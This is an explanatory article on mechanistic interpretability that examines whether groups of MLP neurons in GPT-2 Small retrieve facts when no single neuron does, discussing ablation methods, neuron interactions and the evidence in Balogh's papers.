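# Testing whether groups of MLP neurons retrieve facts when no single neuron does

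## What a neuron adds to a prediction, and what counts as retrieving a fact

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, component by component. One of its long-running questions is where a language model stores facts. Given the text "The capital of France is", a competent model continues with "Paris". "Paris" is not in the prompt, so the link between country and city must come from the model's weights. About two thirds of the weights in a typical transformer, the design behind most language models, are in its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which many papers call feed-forward layers. Each MLP layer adds up the outputs of thousands of small units called neurons. One neuron might supply "Paris" alone, or a group might supply it when no single neuron does. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, argued that the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small,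 a 124-million-parameter model released by OpenAI in 2019, mostly amplifies answers already present instead of retrieving them. Whether the evidence supports this claim depends on what "retrieve" means and on whether one tests neurons singly or in groups.

### From the prompt to a score for every token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and "The capital of France is" contains five. At each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, this vector has 768 numbers. It starts out representing only the token and its position, and each of the model's twelve layers then adds to it twice, once from attention and once from an MLP. Attention carries information from earlier positions to the current one, so information about "France" can reach the position of "is". An MLP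 works on one position at a time.

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream at "is". For each token t in the vocabulary, it then takes the dot product of the normalised stream with the token's unembedding vector, u_t. This gives the token's logit, a score that can be positive or negative. The model then converts the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

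Every layer only adds to the residual stream, so the final stream is a sum. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) define a component as anything that adds its output to the stream, including a single neuron. They split the logit of the next token into one contribution from each component.

### The MLP as a sum over neurons

Write x for the vector that enters an MLP layer. Neuron i takes the dot product of x with a fixed input vector k_i, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. What comes out is a single number, the activation h_i(x). The neuron also has an output vector w_i, which training has fixed, and the layer's output is

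MLP(x) = Σ h_i(x) w_i + b

with 3,072 terms in the sum for GPT-2 Small. A change of prompt changes the activations and nothing else. The constant vector b is the same for France as for Italy, so it cannot carry the difference between them. GPT-2's nonlinear function, GELU, gives values that are mostly positive or near zero but dip to about −0.17, so a neuron can push weakly against its own output vector. Many newer models use a gated MLP, in which the activation is a product of two readings of x. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, write the gated layer as the same kind of sum, though its activations can be large with either sign.

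To find what neuron i adds to the logit of token t, leave the final normalisation aside for a moment and take the dot product of u_t with the layer's output. The sum breaks into separate terms, and neuron i's term is its direct contribution:

c_i(t) = h_i w_i·u_t

Suppose a neuron has activation 2 on the France prompt, and w_i·u_t is 0.3 for "Paris" and 0.4 for "Rome". The neuron adds 0.6 to the logit of "Paris" and 0.8 to the logit of "Rome", so it favours "Rome" even though it raises the logit of the right answer.

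The final normalisation, LayerNorm, subtracts the stream's mean, divides by its standard deviation σ, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias vector β. The subtraction and the gain are the same linear operation on every prompt, so one can fold them into u_t; call the result ũ_t. The direct contribution in the units of the model's real logits is then

c_i(t) = h_i w_i·ũ_t / σ

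The scale σ multiplies a neuron's contributions to all tokens by the same factor, so it cannot change which token receives the largest contribution. The bias adds β·u_t to the logit of each token t. This amount does not come from any neuron and is the same on every prompt, but it differs between tokens and can change their final ranking. The token with the largest summed contribution from an MLP may therefore not be the token the model outputs, even before counting what the other layers add.

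These contributions largely cancel. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) computed them for MLP neurons and individual attention channels in eighteen models. The contributions against the predicted token totalled a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. In a model he trained on GPT-2 Small's architecture, 53 components were enough to reach 90% of the net contribution, while reaching 90% of the sum of absolute contributions took 23,971.

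### Direct contribution and total effect

The direct contribution leaves out everything that later layers do with a neuron's output. A neuron in the middle of the model might write a vector nearly orthogonal to u_t for "Paris", which a later layer then converts into the direction for "Paris". The neuron's direct contribution would be near zero even though the answer depended on it. The total effect also includes this influence through later layers. It is measured by changing the neuron's activation, recomputing every later layer, and comparing the outputs. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) states the distinction in the language of causal models. Both effects are measured by setting the component to a new value, but the direct effect holds everything else at its original value, while the total effect lets the change spread.

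They measured both effects for whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts, and the two agreed poorly outside the late layers. The total effect was often smaller because later layers changed their outputs and partly compensated for the removed layer. Oskin found a similar shortfall for individual components. When he removed the 4, 16 or 64 largest contributors to a prediction, the token's logit fell by only 42 to 50 percent of the sum of their contributions.

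For a neuron in the last MLP, at the last token, only the LayerNorm follows, so the two measures differ only through σ. That difference can still matter, because removing a component usually shrinks the stream. The model then divides by a smaller σ, and all remaining contributions grow. Rushing and Nanda show that if σ becomes σ′, the logit changes by (σ/σ′ − 1) times its old value, plus σ/σ′ times the change in the component's direct contribution. For example, if a token with a logit of 10 loses a contribution of 0.1 and σ falls by one percent, the logit is still exactly 10. In one last-layer attention head of the model Pythia-160M, they found cases where deleting a positive contribution raised the correct token's logit.

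Oskin addresses this by measuring the margin, the logit of the answer minus that of its strongest rival. A shift common to all tokens cancels out, and the margin reaches zero exactly when the prediction flips. When studying facts, one can also choose the rival to suit the question. Comparing "Paris" with "Rome" tests whether the model has the right capital, while comparing "Paris" with "the" mostly tests whether it expects a city at all.

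### Four values to put in a neuron's place

To measure a neuron's total effect, an experimenter has to replace its activation with another value, a step called ablation. Four choices of value are common.

- Zero ablation sets h_i to 0, so that the neuron adds nothing.
- Mean ablation sets h_i to its average over some collection of prompts.
- Resample ablation gives h_i the value it had on another prompt, drawn at random.
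- Patching gives h_i the value it had on a prompt that the experimenter chose, such as "The capital of Italy is".

The names vary somewhat between papers. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) lists the chosen-prompt version separately as counterfactual ablation, whereas other papers classify it as resampling.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for an activation. If a neuron is active at 1.5 on nearly all text, 0 is an unusual value for it, and later layers may respond to that unusual value as well as to the lost information. Mean and resample ablation stay closer to normal values but remove less. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that they delete the information that varies across the collection of prompts and preserve whatever is constant in it. Replacing a neuron's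 activation with its mean over many prompts of the form "The capital of X is" keeps its usual push towards city names and removes only the part specific to France. Using the mean over ordinary web text also removes most of the push towards cities. Patching from the Italy prompt is narrower still, since it replaces whatever the neuron does for France with whatever it does for Italy.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these choices on one scale. For a pair of prompts, the neuron's original value is at +1, its value on the partner prompt is at −1, and the midpoint is at 0, so any replacement value has a position on the scale. If a neuron has activation 2.0 on the France prompt and 0.5 on the Italy prompt, patching in the Italy value moves it to −1, and zero ablation moves it to about −1.7, further from the France value than the Italy value is. For a neuron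 with activations of 2.0 and −0.1, zero ablation moves it only to about −0.9. Zero ablation is therefore a stronger intervention on some neurons than on others, and two neurons may show different zero-ablation effects for that reason alone.

How much the choice of replacement matters depends on the experiment. When Oskin removed a few important components, the three standard replacements (zero, mean, resample) changed the same predictions to within seven percentage points. The choice matters much more when an experiment keeps a small group of neurons and replaces everything else, because the replacements then make up nearly all of the layer's output. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested groups of arithmetic neurons this way, setting the other late-layer MLP neurons to their average values over other arithmetic problems. A group that passes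 this test can supply the particular answer when the other neurons already have values typical of arithmetic, which is a weaker result than producing the answer without them.

### The MLP as a key-value memory

The idea that MLP layers retrieve facts owes much to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which describes the sum above as a lookup. The input vector k_i is a key that matches some pattern in the text, the output vector w_i is the value stored under that key, and the activation measures how well the text matches the key. On the simplest version of this reading, some neuron has a key that matches "capital" together with "France" and a value that points towards "Paris".

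The evidence came from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. Annotators read the 25 text fragments that most activated each of 160 sampled neurons, and found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. The match between a neuron's output and its text was looser. In the upper layers, the token that a neuron's output vector favoured most was the real next word of its top fragment for up to 3.5 percent of neurons, compared with 0.0004 percent expected by chance.

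A result in the same paper counts against looking for one neuron per answer. Across 4,000 text fragments, between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's neurons were active at once. In every layer, for at least about 68 percent of the fragments, the top token of the layer's total output was not the top token of any single neuron in it. Geva and colleagues did not check whether the layer's top token was correct, so this figure does not measure factual recall. It does mean that if the MLP is a memory, its output usually blends many entries.

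### Retrieving and amplifying

An MLP can raise the logit of "Paris" without having stored anything about France, because earlier layers may already have written "Paris" into the residual stream and the MLP may only strengthen it. A usable definition of retrieval therefore needs three conditions. The neurons' summed contributions should favour "Paris" over rivals such as "Rome", and this preference should switch to "Rome" when the prompt names Italy. The preference should also be absent from the residual stream entering the layer, since neurons that only widen an existing margin are amplifying the answer rather than retrieving it.

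Some neurons amplify a direction they detect in the residual stream. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) calls them enrichment neurons and describes one that promotes "review" when "review" is already present in the stream. It also describes depletion neurons, which reduce a direction they detect.

The direct contribution doesn't distinguish a retrieving neuron from an amplifying one. A retrieving neuron might have an input vector that matches "France" and an output vector that points to "Paris", while an amplifying neuron's input and output vectors might both point to "Paris". Both neurons would be active on the France prompt and inactive on the Italy prompt, and they could add equally to the logit of "Paris". They differ in the input that activates them, so an experimenter would have to edit the stream to tell them apart, removing whatever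 favours "Paris" and leaving "France" in place. Only the retrieving neuron should stay active after this edit.

That experiment assumes that one can recognise "Paris" in the stream, which is doubtful before the last few layers. Applying the unembedding vectors to the stream early, the obvious method, may miss an answer that a middle layer holds in a different form. Oskin tested how well one can predict what a mid-model component passes on to a later one. Scoring the sender through the unembedding and the receiver in its own layer's terms gave a correlation of −0.02, while scoring both in the receiver's terms gave +0.28. A stream that seems to lack "Paris" may therefore hold it in another form, and a layer that converts that form into an output would look as if it had retrieved the fact.

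Retrieval can also be a matter of degree. In one of Balogh's tests, the complete GPT-2 Small ranks "Paris" only fifth after a prompt ending in "France is". If a layer raises a token from twentieth place to fifth, the residual stream already had some evidence for the token and the layer added more, so it is unclear whether the layer retrieved the fact. Geva and colleagues found that an MLP layer seldom replaces the stream's top token with the one the layer itself ranks highest. When the top token does change, the new one is usually a third token, and they suggest that the layer may work by suppressing the old one. Lowering the score of "Rome" widens the margin of "Paris" over "Rome" just as raising the score of "Paris" does. A definition of retrieval that counts only increases in the right answer's score would miss this effect.

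### Three claims about one layer

"The MLP does not retrieve the fact" can mean at least three things. The single-neuron claim is that no neuron retrieves it alone. The whole-layer claim is that the summed output of all the neurons does not retrieve it. The subset claim is that no combination of neurons, of any size, retrieves it. The following example compares these claims using invented numbers for a layer with three neurons and three candidate tokens. In this deliberately simple test, a group of neurons passes if its summed direct contributions rank "Paris" first.

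| Neurons | Paris | London | Rome | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | −2 | London |
| B | 2 | −2 | 3 | Rome |
| C | −3 | 0 | 1 | Rome |
| A + B | 4 | 1 | 1 | Paris |
| A + B + C | 1 | 1 | 2 | Rome |

In this example, no single neuron ranks "Paris" first, and neither does the whole layer, so the single-neuron claim and the whole-layer claim are both true. The subset claim is false because neurons A and B together rank "Paris" first. Each favours "Paris" too weakly to do this alone, but their errors about London and Rome cancel when the two are combined. Adding C then moves "Paris" out of first place.

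The subset claim is the strongest of the three. Each single neuron is a subset, and so is the full layer, so if no subset passes, neither does any neuron or the layer (setting aside the constant b). The two weaker claims do not imply the subset claim, and neither implies the other. Without C, the layer in the table passes even though every neuron fails. A layer could also fail despite containing a neuron that favours "Paris" on its own, if several others outweigh it.

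For one MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, testing the single-neuron claim takes 3,072 checks per prompt, and testing the whole-layer claim takes one. The subset claim covers more than 10^924 groups, and a test of it also needs a restriction to be very informative. Without one, a search through thousands of output vectors could probably find a group that ranks almost any token chosen in advance first, including "Paris" on the Italy prompt. Retrieval, by definition, requires the output to change with the subject, so the group should stay the same across prompts. Changes in its activations alone should produce "Paris" for France and "Rome" for Italy.

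## Why testing neurons one at a time cannot settle the question

Studies of single neurons usually run one of two tests. The solo test checks whether one neuron's contributions alone rank the right answer first. The removal test checks whether the right answer loses first place when one neuron is removed and the rest are left in place. Both tests can come out negative for every neuron in a group that produces the right answer. A few small sums show how this can happen. They use a vocabulary of four tokens ("Paris", "Rome", "the" and "blue") and the direct contributions to their logits from invented neurons, unrelated to the three in the earlier table.

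### Cooperation

| Neurons | Paris | Rome | the | blue | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Rome |
| B | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | the |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | blue |
| A + B | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | Paris |
| A + C | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | Paris |
| B + C | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | Paris |
| A + B + C | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Paris |

A, B and C each fail the solo test, but their sum puts "Paris" first by 6 to 3 because all three support "Paris" and each one's error falls on a different token. They also fail the removal test, because when one neuron is removed, the other two still put "Paris" first by 4 to 3. The prediction becomes wrong only when the experimenter removes two neurons together.

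Recording the margin instead of the prediction would reveal an effect earlier, since each removal cuts the lead of "Paris" from 3 to 1. In a real layer, the drop may be very small. If 300 neurons contribute equally, removing one reduces the support by 1/300.

Single-neuron results can rule out a group in one situation. If every neuron in the layer adds at least as much to "Rome" as to "Paris", then so does every sum of them, and no group can put "Paris" ahead of "Rome". This doesn't apply to A, B and C because a different rival beats "Paris" in each. Showing that every neuron's top token is wrong is therefore not enough to rule out a group, because the same rival must match or beat the answer in every neuron. Such a rival is unlikely to exist among thousands of neurons with both positive and negative contributions.

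In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found cooperation of this kind in how the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia-2.8b completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Some attention heads read the subject and promote things connected with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others read the relation and promote countries in general, such as "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" gains from both, so it can have the highest total even when individual components rank other tokens higher. They illustrate the idea with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to "true" if the number is divisible by 2, another does the same if it is divisible by 3, and a constant adds 1.5 to "false". "True" therefore wins only when both parts contribute, giving it a total of 2.

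The cooperating components in that study were mostly attention heads. At the last token, the summed output of the MLPs raised many attributes that fitted the relation, but raised the correct one less than the others. Because this result measures only the sum, it is weaker evidence against factual retrieval by those MLPs than it appears. Some neurons could favor the correct country while others oppose it, and the sum would not show this.

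### Cancellation

Cooperating neurons can each look weak. Neurons that cancel can look strong and irrelevant, as D and E do here.

| Neurons | Paris | Rome | the | blue | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1 | −2 | 6 | 0 | the |
| E | 1 | 2 | −6 | 0 | Rome |
| D + E | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Paris |

Someone labelling neurons by the token each one promotes most would file D under function words and E under Rome. When the two neurons' outputs are added, their large contributions to "the" cancel, as do their contributions to "Rome", leaving only the small amount each adds to "Paris". The removal test detects these neurons, because removing either one changes the prediction, but it suggests the wrong explanation. Without E the prediction is "the", so E would seem to matter only because it suppresses "the".

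In Oskin's sums, the contributions against a token far exceeded the net contribution in its favour, which suggests that cancellation is common. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) identified individual neurons that could contribute to this cancellation. They examined five models that shared the architecture of GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer relative of GPT-2 Small, and differed only in the random seed at the start of training. They compared each neuron's output vector with the unembedding vector of every token. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and have little effect on most others. Suppression neurons lower the logits of such a set, for example tokens containing an opening parenthesis. Partition neurons raise the logits of one part of the vocabulary and lower those of the rest.

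Prediction neurons became steadily more common from about the middle of the network onwards. At the very end, suppression neurons suddenly became much more numerous. All five models showed this pattern, and five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters gave largely the same result. A study of the last MLP therefore covers the part of the network where neurons that suppress particular tokens are most common.

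Many classes of token had several neurons that promote them and several that suppress them. Neurons that suppress years were active far more often when the next token was a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons become active when a year is plausible but not certain. They also suggest that promoters and suppressors form an ensemble, in which each neuron makes a rough estimate with its own errors and the sum is better calibrated than any single neuron's estimate. If so, the model's estimate that a year comes next exists only in the sum. They infer the ensemble from weights and activations, which are weaker evidence than ablating the neurons together would give.

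Many neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 Small may also cancel each other out. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) identifies seven neurons in this layer that are active on most tokens. The layer's output vector has an average length of about 70 when all seven are active and 194 when none is. Balogh attributes the shorter output to the contributions of the layer's 3,072 neurons approximately cancelling. Length alone cannot establish this, because weaker activations would also shorten the output.

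In the same paper, setting neuron 2123 to zero changed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by less than 0.1 percent. Removing the layer's entire MLP raised perplexity by between 10.1 and 43.3 percent, depending on how many of the seven neurons were active. Balogh reasonably concludes that no single neuron is a bottleneck, but the contrast does not demonstrate that neurons interact. If all 3,072 neurons contributed equally and independently to a 43.3 percent increase, removing one would raise perplexity by less than 0.02 percent.

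### An answer retrieved and then suppressed

If the group contains A, B, C and a neuron G that contributes −6 to "Paris" and nothing to the other tokens, the total becomes 0 for "Paris" and 3 for each of its rivals. "Paris" then ranks last, but removing G alone leaves the subset A + B + C, for which "Paris" ranks first. The removal test can therefore reveal suppression, provided the researcher looks for answers that appear after a removal as well as answers that vanish.

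Whether this group retrieves "Paris" depends on what one means by retrieval. If it means that the layer contributes to the model's prediction of "Paris", the answer is no, because the layer's total output makes "Paris" less likely. But the fact may still be stored in the group, since A, B and C supply it and G only hides it. Where the fact is stored matters to anyone trying to delete it from the model, because a later change that disables G would bring it back.

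The second answer has the same problem as an unrestricted search, which can make almost any token win. Leaving out G therefore needs a good independent reason, such as that G carries no information about France. Suppose G lowered every capital by 6 whenever a capital was likely. "Paris" would then have 0 and "Rome" −3, so "Paris" would keep the lead of 3 that A, B and C gave it. Comparing "Paris" with another capital would show the retrieval without leaving out any neuron. If G instead lowered only "Paris", and only on prompts about France, it would be as specific to the fact as A, B and C, and there would be no good reason to exclude it.

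*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) describes a real case in which the suppression comes in a later layer than the answer. Lv and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 225 prompts about capitals, combining 15 countries with 15 wordings. In the last layer, the probability of the correct capital, decoded from the residual stream, was 13.41 percent after attention and 5.53 percent after the MLP. Many of that layer's attention heads were copying frequent tokens such as "and" from the first position of the prompt. They stopped this by letting the heads attend only to the final position, and they also subtracted a fixed vector, estimated for the MLP, from the residual stream. Together, these changes raised the final probability to 25.93 percent.

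Like the constant b, the subtracted vector is the same for every country, so it cannot select the right capital. The last layer here resembles the version of G that lowers all capitals, and knowledge of the correct capital must come from elsewhere in the model. Lv and colleagues interpret the suppression as a hedge against confident mistakes, though they call their hypothesis about the last MLP anecdotal because they could test it only on GPT-2 models. Their result shows that a correct answer can lose more than half its probability in the last layer after earlier components have supplied it, but not that the last MLP retrieves anything.

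In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh found that groups of neurons in that last MLP can suppress the right answer. For each of 20 factual prompts, he set to zero the 20 neurons that a standard attribution method ranked as most influential. The probability of the right answer rose on 17 of the prompts, and by 8.0 percentage points on average. This test measures the net effect of each group, but not the effects of its individual neurons. For example, removing A, B, C and G together would raise "Paris" relative to its rivals, even though three of the four neurons support it.

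### Measuring the interaction

In these examples, the effect of a group seems to exceed or contradict what its members do alone. To put a number on the difference, choose a measure, such as the logit of "Paris", and write E(S) for the change in it when the neurons in group S are added and none of the others are present. (This E is a function and has nothing to do with neuron E.) The interaction of two neurons i and j is

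I(i,j) = E(ij) − E(i) − E(j)

It is zero when the effect of the pair is the sum of the two separate effects. For three neurons,

I(i,j,k) = E(ijk) − E(ij) − E(ik) − E(jk) + E(i) + E(j) + E(k)

Each neuron belongs to two of the three pairs, so subtracting the pairs takes away each neuron's own effect twice, and the last three terms add it back once. The same correction, known as inclusion and exclusion, works for a group of any size:

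I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) E(T)

where the sum runs over all subgroups T of S, including S itself, and |S| is the number of neurons in S. The interactions of all the subgroups, single neurons included, add up to E(S).

The contributions of A, B and C differ only in which rival they favour, so one row per measure describes all three. All four tokens start with a logit of 0, so each has a probability of 0.25 and none ranks first.

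| Measure | One neuron | Two | Three | Pair interaction | Triple interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Paris" | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Margin over the strongest rival | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| "Paris" first (1) or not (0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Change in probability of "Paris" | 0.001 | 0.320 | 0.620 | 0.319 | −0.338 |

The three neurons make the same contributions under all four measures, but they do not interact on the logit of "Paris" and interact strongly on the other three measures. In the probability row, one neuron alone moves "Paris" from 25.0 to 25.1 percent, while all three together bring it to 87.0 percent. Probabilities depend on exponentials of the logits, so equal changes in a logit do not produce equal changes in probability.

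The margin shows an interaction for a different reason. The single-neuron margins are measured against different rivals, since the strongest rival is "Rome" for A and "the" for B. If the rival is always "Rome", the margins are −1 for A and 2 each for B and C, and the interaction disappears because every group's margin is the sum of its members' margins.

A triple interaction can be negative even when the third neuron does not lower the score. When the score measures whether "Paris" comes first, any pair of the neurons already scores 1. The three pair interactions are each 1 and add up to 3, but the score cannot exceed 1, so the triple interaction has to be −2.

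The interaction between two neurons depends on the starting point as well as the measure. Most ablation experiments start with the complete group and remove neurons from it. In the group of A, B and C, removing one neuron lowers the margin over the strongest rival by 2 and removing two lowers it by 4, so the pair interaction is zero. If the experimenter instead starts with none of the neurons and adds them, the same pair has an interaction of 3 on the same measure. Two studies could therefore report different interactions for the same neurons and both be correct.

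### The last layer and earlier layers

If the LayerNorm scale σ stays fixed, the direct contributions of neurons in the last MLP to the logits add exactly, so the single-neuron measurements determine the result for every group. For GPT-2 Small, a table with one contribution for each neuron and each vocabulary token would have about 154 million entries per prompt. A researcher could rank the tokens for any group by adding its neurons' rows and sorting the sums. The solo test ranks the tokens in each row separately and keeps only the top one, so it discards the values needed to compute those sums.

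σ does not always stay fixed. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues studied six neurons in GPT-2 Small's last MLP that have long output vectors but hardly change any logit directly. About a dozen of the 768 directions in the residual stream have almost no influence on the logits, and these neurons write almost entirely along those directions. Their output lengthens the residual stream vector, which increases σ. The larger σ shrinks all the logits together and makes the model less confident. Gurnee and colleagues had called these neurons entropy neurons; entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability.

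Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its mean, once letting σ change and once holding it constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the model's loss changed by about the same amount either way. For the entropy neurons, holding σ constant could remove most of the effect. On repeated text, where the model is usually very confident, preventing the activation of one entropy neuron, neuron 2378, from rising above its mean reduced entropy by up to 70 percent.

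Changes in σ can produce interactions between neurons even when neither contributes directly to any token. Suppose the residual stream has length 10, and two neurons write 7.5 and −7.5 along a direction that is orthogonal to the stream and affects no logit. Either neuron alone lengthens the stream to 12.5, which shrinks a logit of 10 to 8. Together they cancel, so the logit stays at 10. Each neuron's separate effect is −2 and their joint effect is 0, so the interaction is 4. The ranking of the tokens does not change, apart from the small influence of LayerNorm's fixed bias.

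Real models contain opposed neurons of this type. In one of the GPT-2 Medium models, Gurnee and colleagues found two neurons whose output vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.886, where −1 means exactly opposite directions. Increasing one neuron's activation raised σ and flattened the model's predictions, while increasing the other's lowered σ and sharpened them. The two neurons are in neighbouring layers, so an experiment confined to one MLP cannot include both.

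Entropy neurons also make top-token labels doubtful. Five of the six that Stolfo and colleagues examined are among the 27 neurons that *Darkness Visible* assigns functions to. Balogh places three of them in a group of five that pushes towards function words, and the other two in a group of ten that suppresses wrong candidates. But any output vector has a top token, even if it has little effect on that token. By Balogh's measurements, the group of five accounts for 54 percent of the output length on tokens where neuron 2123 is strongly active, but setting all five to zero raised overall perplexity by only 0.2 percent. This would be odd if they mainly promoted particular words. For at least three of them, an effect on σ is a more plausible explanation.

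Measuring the effect of every neuron in an earlier layer separately would not determine what a group of them does, because later layers respond nonlinearly to the neurons' summed output. A later neuron may activate only when two earlier ones are active together, or later components may compensate for a loss through self-repair. To measure a group's total effect, the experimenter has to change the whole group at once.

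Lv and colleagues found that even a whole layer can look irrelevant when its output is decoded alone. The output of GPT-2 Small's second-to-last MLP gave both the country and its capital a probability of practically zero, yet adding this output to the residual stream moved the capital ahead of the country for the first time. Suppose the stream gives "France" a score of 5 and "Paris" a score of 4, and the layer subtracts 3 from "France" and 1 from "Paris". "Paris" now leads by 3 to 2, even though neither token would rank near the top if the layer's output were decoded alone.

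This result is limited evidence of factual retrieval. A capital can overtake a country's name simply because the model predicts that a city should come next. Lv and colleagues attribute the change mainly to a single vector fitted across all the prompts, and such a vector can favour cities over countries without selecting the right city.

### The number of possible groups

*Darkness Visible* leaves about 3,040 neurons in the last MLP without a named function, and Balogh describes whatever knowledge they hold as distributed among them. These neurons form about 4.6 million pairs, 4.7 billion triples and 3.6 trillion groups of four. Counting subsets of every size, there are 2^3040, or roughly 10^915. At a thousand groups per second, testing every pair on one prompt would take 77 minutes, every triple 54 days, and every group of four more than a century.

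A larger group of neurons may retrieve a fact even if every smaller group fails. Suppose three neurons each add 2 to the score for "Paris" and 5 to the score for a rival answer, with a different rival for each neuron. "Paris" loses 2 to 5 with any one neuron and 4 to 5 with any pair, but wins 6 to 5 with all three. More generally, for any group size k, if each of k neurons adds 1 to "Paris" and k − ½ to its own rival, all k together succeed and every smaller group drawn from them fails. A researcher who had tested every group of up to four neurons could therefore still miss a group of five that retrieves the fact.

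## The GPT-2 Small experiments behind the claim that the MLP does not retrieve facts

In the April 2026 version of *Darkness Visible*, Balogh's evidence about facts comes from groups of neurons. He added up the outputs of about 3,040 neurons in GPT-2 Small's last MLP, and he zeroed or transplanted 20 neurons at a time. No experiment checks whether a single neuron can answer a factual prompt, and the only single-neuron ablation he cites, that of neuron 2123, was measured on ordinary text. The strength of his conclusion that the MLP does not retrieve facts therefore depends on which combinations he tried and what he required them to do to count as retrieving facts.

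### The split into 27 named neurons and about 3,040 others

Balogh ran GPT-2 Small on 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles and recorded which neurons in the last MLP were active. He started with neuron 2123, whose activation exceeds 1.0 on 11.3 percent of the tokens. He sorted 20 neurons, including 2123, into three groups by how often each was active on those tokens. He also added the seven neurons from his earlier paper that he calls "consensus" neurons. They are usually active, but seldom when 2123 is strongly active.

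| Group | Neurons | Function Balogh assigns | Perplexity when zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | Push towards function words | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | Suppress wrong candidates, repair word fragments | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | Detect paragraph and clause boundaries | −0.3% |
| Consensus | 7 | Track features of ordinary, predictable text | not reported |
| Unnamed | about 3,040 | Adjust signals already in the stream | not reported |

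Some of the statistics behind these groups are weaker than they look. For every pair of Core neurons, the tokens on which both are active make up at least 91 percent of the tokens on which either is. But as Balogh notes, two unrelated neurons that are each active on 95 percent of tokens would overlap by about 90 percent. Only the closest pairs, which overlap by up to 99.8 percent, are clearly linked. His two papers also give different activation rates for neuron 2123, although both use a threshold of 1.0 and a similar amount of Wikipedia text. The rate is 6.2 percent in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* and 11.3 percent in the other paper.

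For the question of facts, the main limitation is that Balogh sorted the neurons by when they are active, without measuring what any of them contributes to a factual answer. The unnamed neurons are those left over, and they may still account for most of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. Zeroing the 20 neurons of the first three groups together raised perplexity by 2.1 percent, while removing the whole MLP raised it by 16.9 percent in the earlier paper. The effects of removing separate groups need not add up to the effect of removing them all, and the seven consensus neurons could account for part of the gap, but the gap is large enough to make the unnamed neurons the natural place to look for facts.

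### Adding up the unnamed neurons

Balogh's main test uses 160 factual prompts in 15 categories. For each prompt, he sorted the unnamed neurons by the length of the vector each one writes, |h_i|·‖w_i‖, and added their outputs from longest to shortest. He then checked where the sum ranked the right answer among the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. An unrestricted search over groups of neurons can make almost any token rank first. Balogh's test avoids this problem because the order in which he added the neurons does not depend on the right answer.

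He ran the test in two versions. The static version adds the raw output vectors w_i, as if every neuron had an activation of 1, and no answer reached the top ten. This is weak evidence against retrieval, because the sum of all the raw vectors is the same for every prompt. It cannot favour "Paris" for France and "Rome" for Italy, whatever the layer has stored. The prompt affects only the order in which the vectors are added.

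The context-dependent version multiplies each output vector by the neuron's actual activation, as the MLP does. With this version, the right answer reached the top ten on 18 of the 160 prompts (11 percent). Balogh gives its median rank as 1,905 in the text and 1,858 in the table, a difference too small to affect the argument.

| Category | Median rank of the answer | Answers in top ten |
|---|---|---|
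| Historical events | 16 | 4 of 10 |
| Physics | 93 | 4 of 10 |
| Music | 554 | 1 of 10 |
| Mathematics | 594 | 1 of 10 |
| Technology | 764 | 3 of 10 |
| Chemistry | 887 | 1 of 10 |
| Astronomy | 1,074 | 1 of 10 |
| Animals | 1,616 | 1 of 10 |
| Historical people | 1,812 | 1 of 15 |
| Geography (location) | 2,316 | 0 of 10 |
| Biology | 3,041 | 0 of 10 |
| Literature and language | 3,240 | 0 of 10 |
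| Food | 8,100 | 0 of 10 |
| Capitals | 14,960 | 0 of 15 |
| Languages of countries | 26,530 | 1 of 10 |

On the speed-of-light prompt "300,000 km per", the neurons' summed output gave "second" the top rank, but after "France is" it ranked "Paris" 6,092nd. Balogh argues that few words can follow "300,000 km per", so the MLP can strengthen the right one, whereas the link between a country and its capital is arbitrary and has to come from elsewhere.

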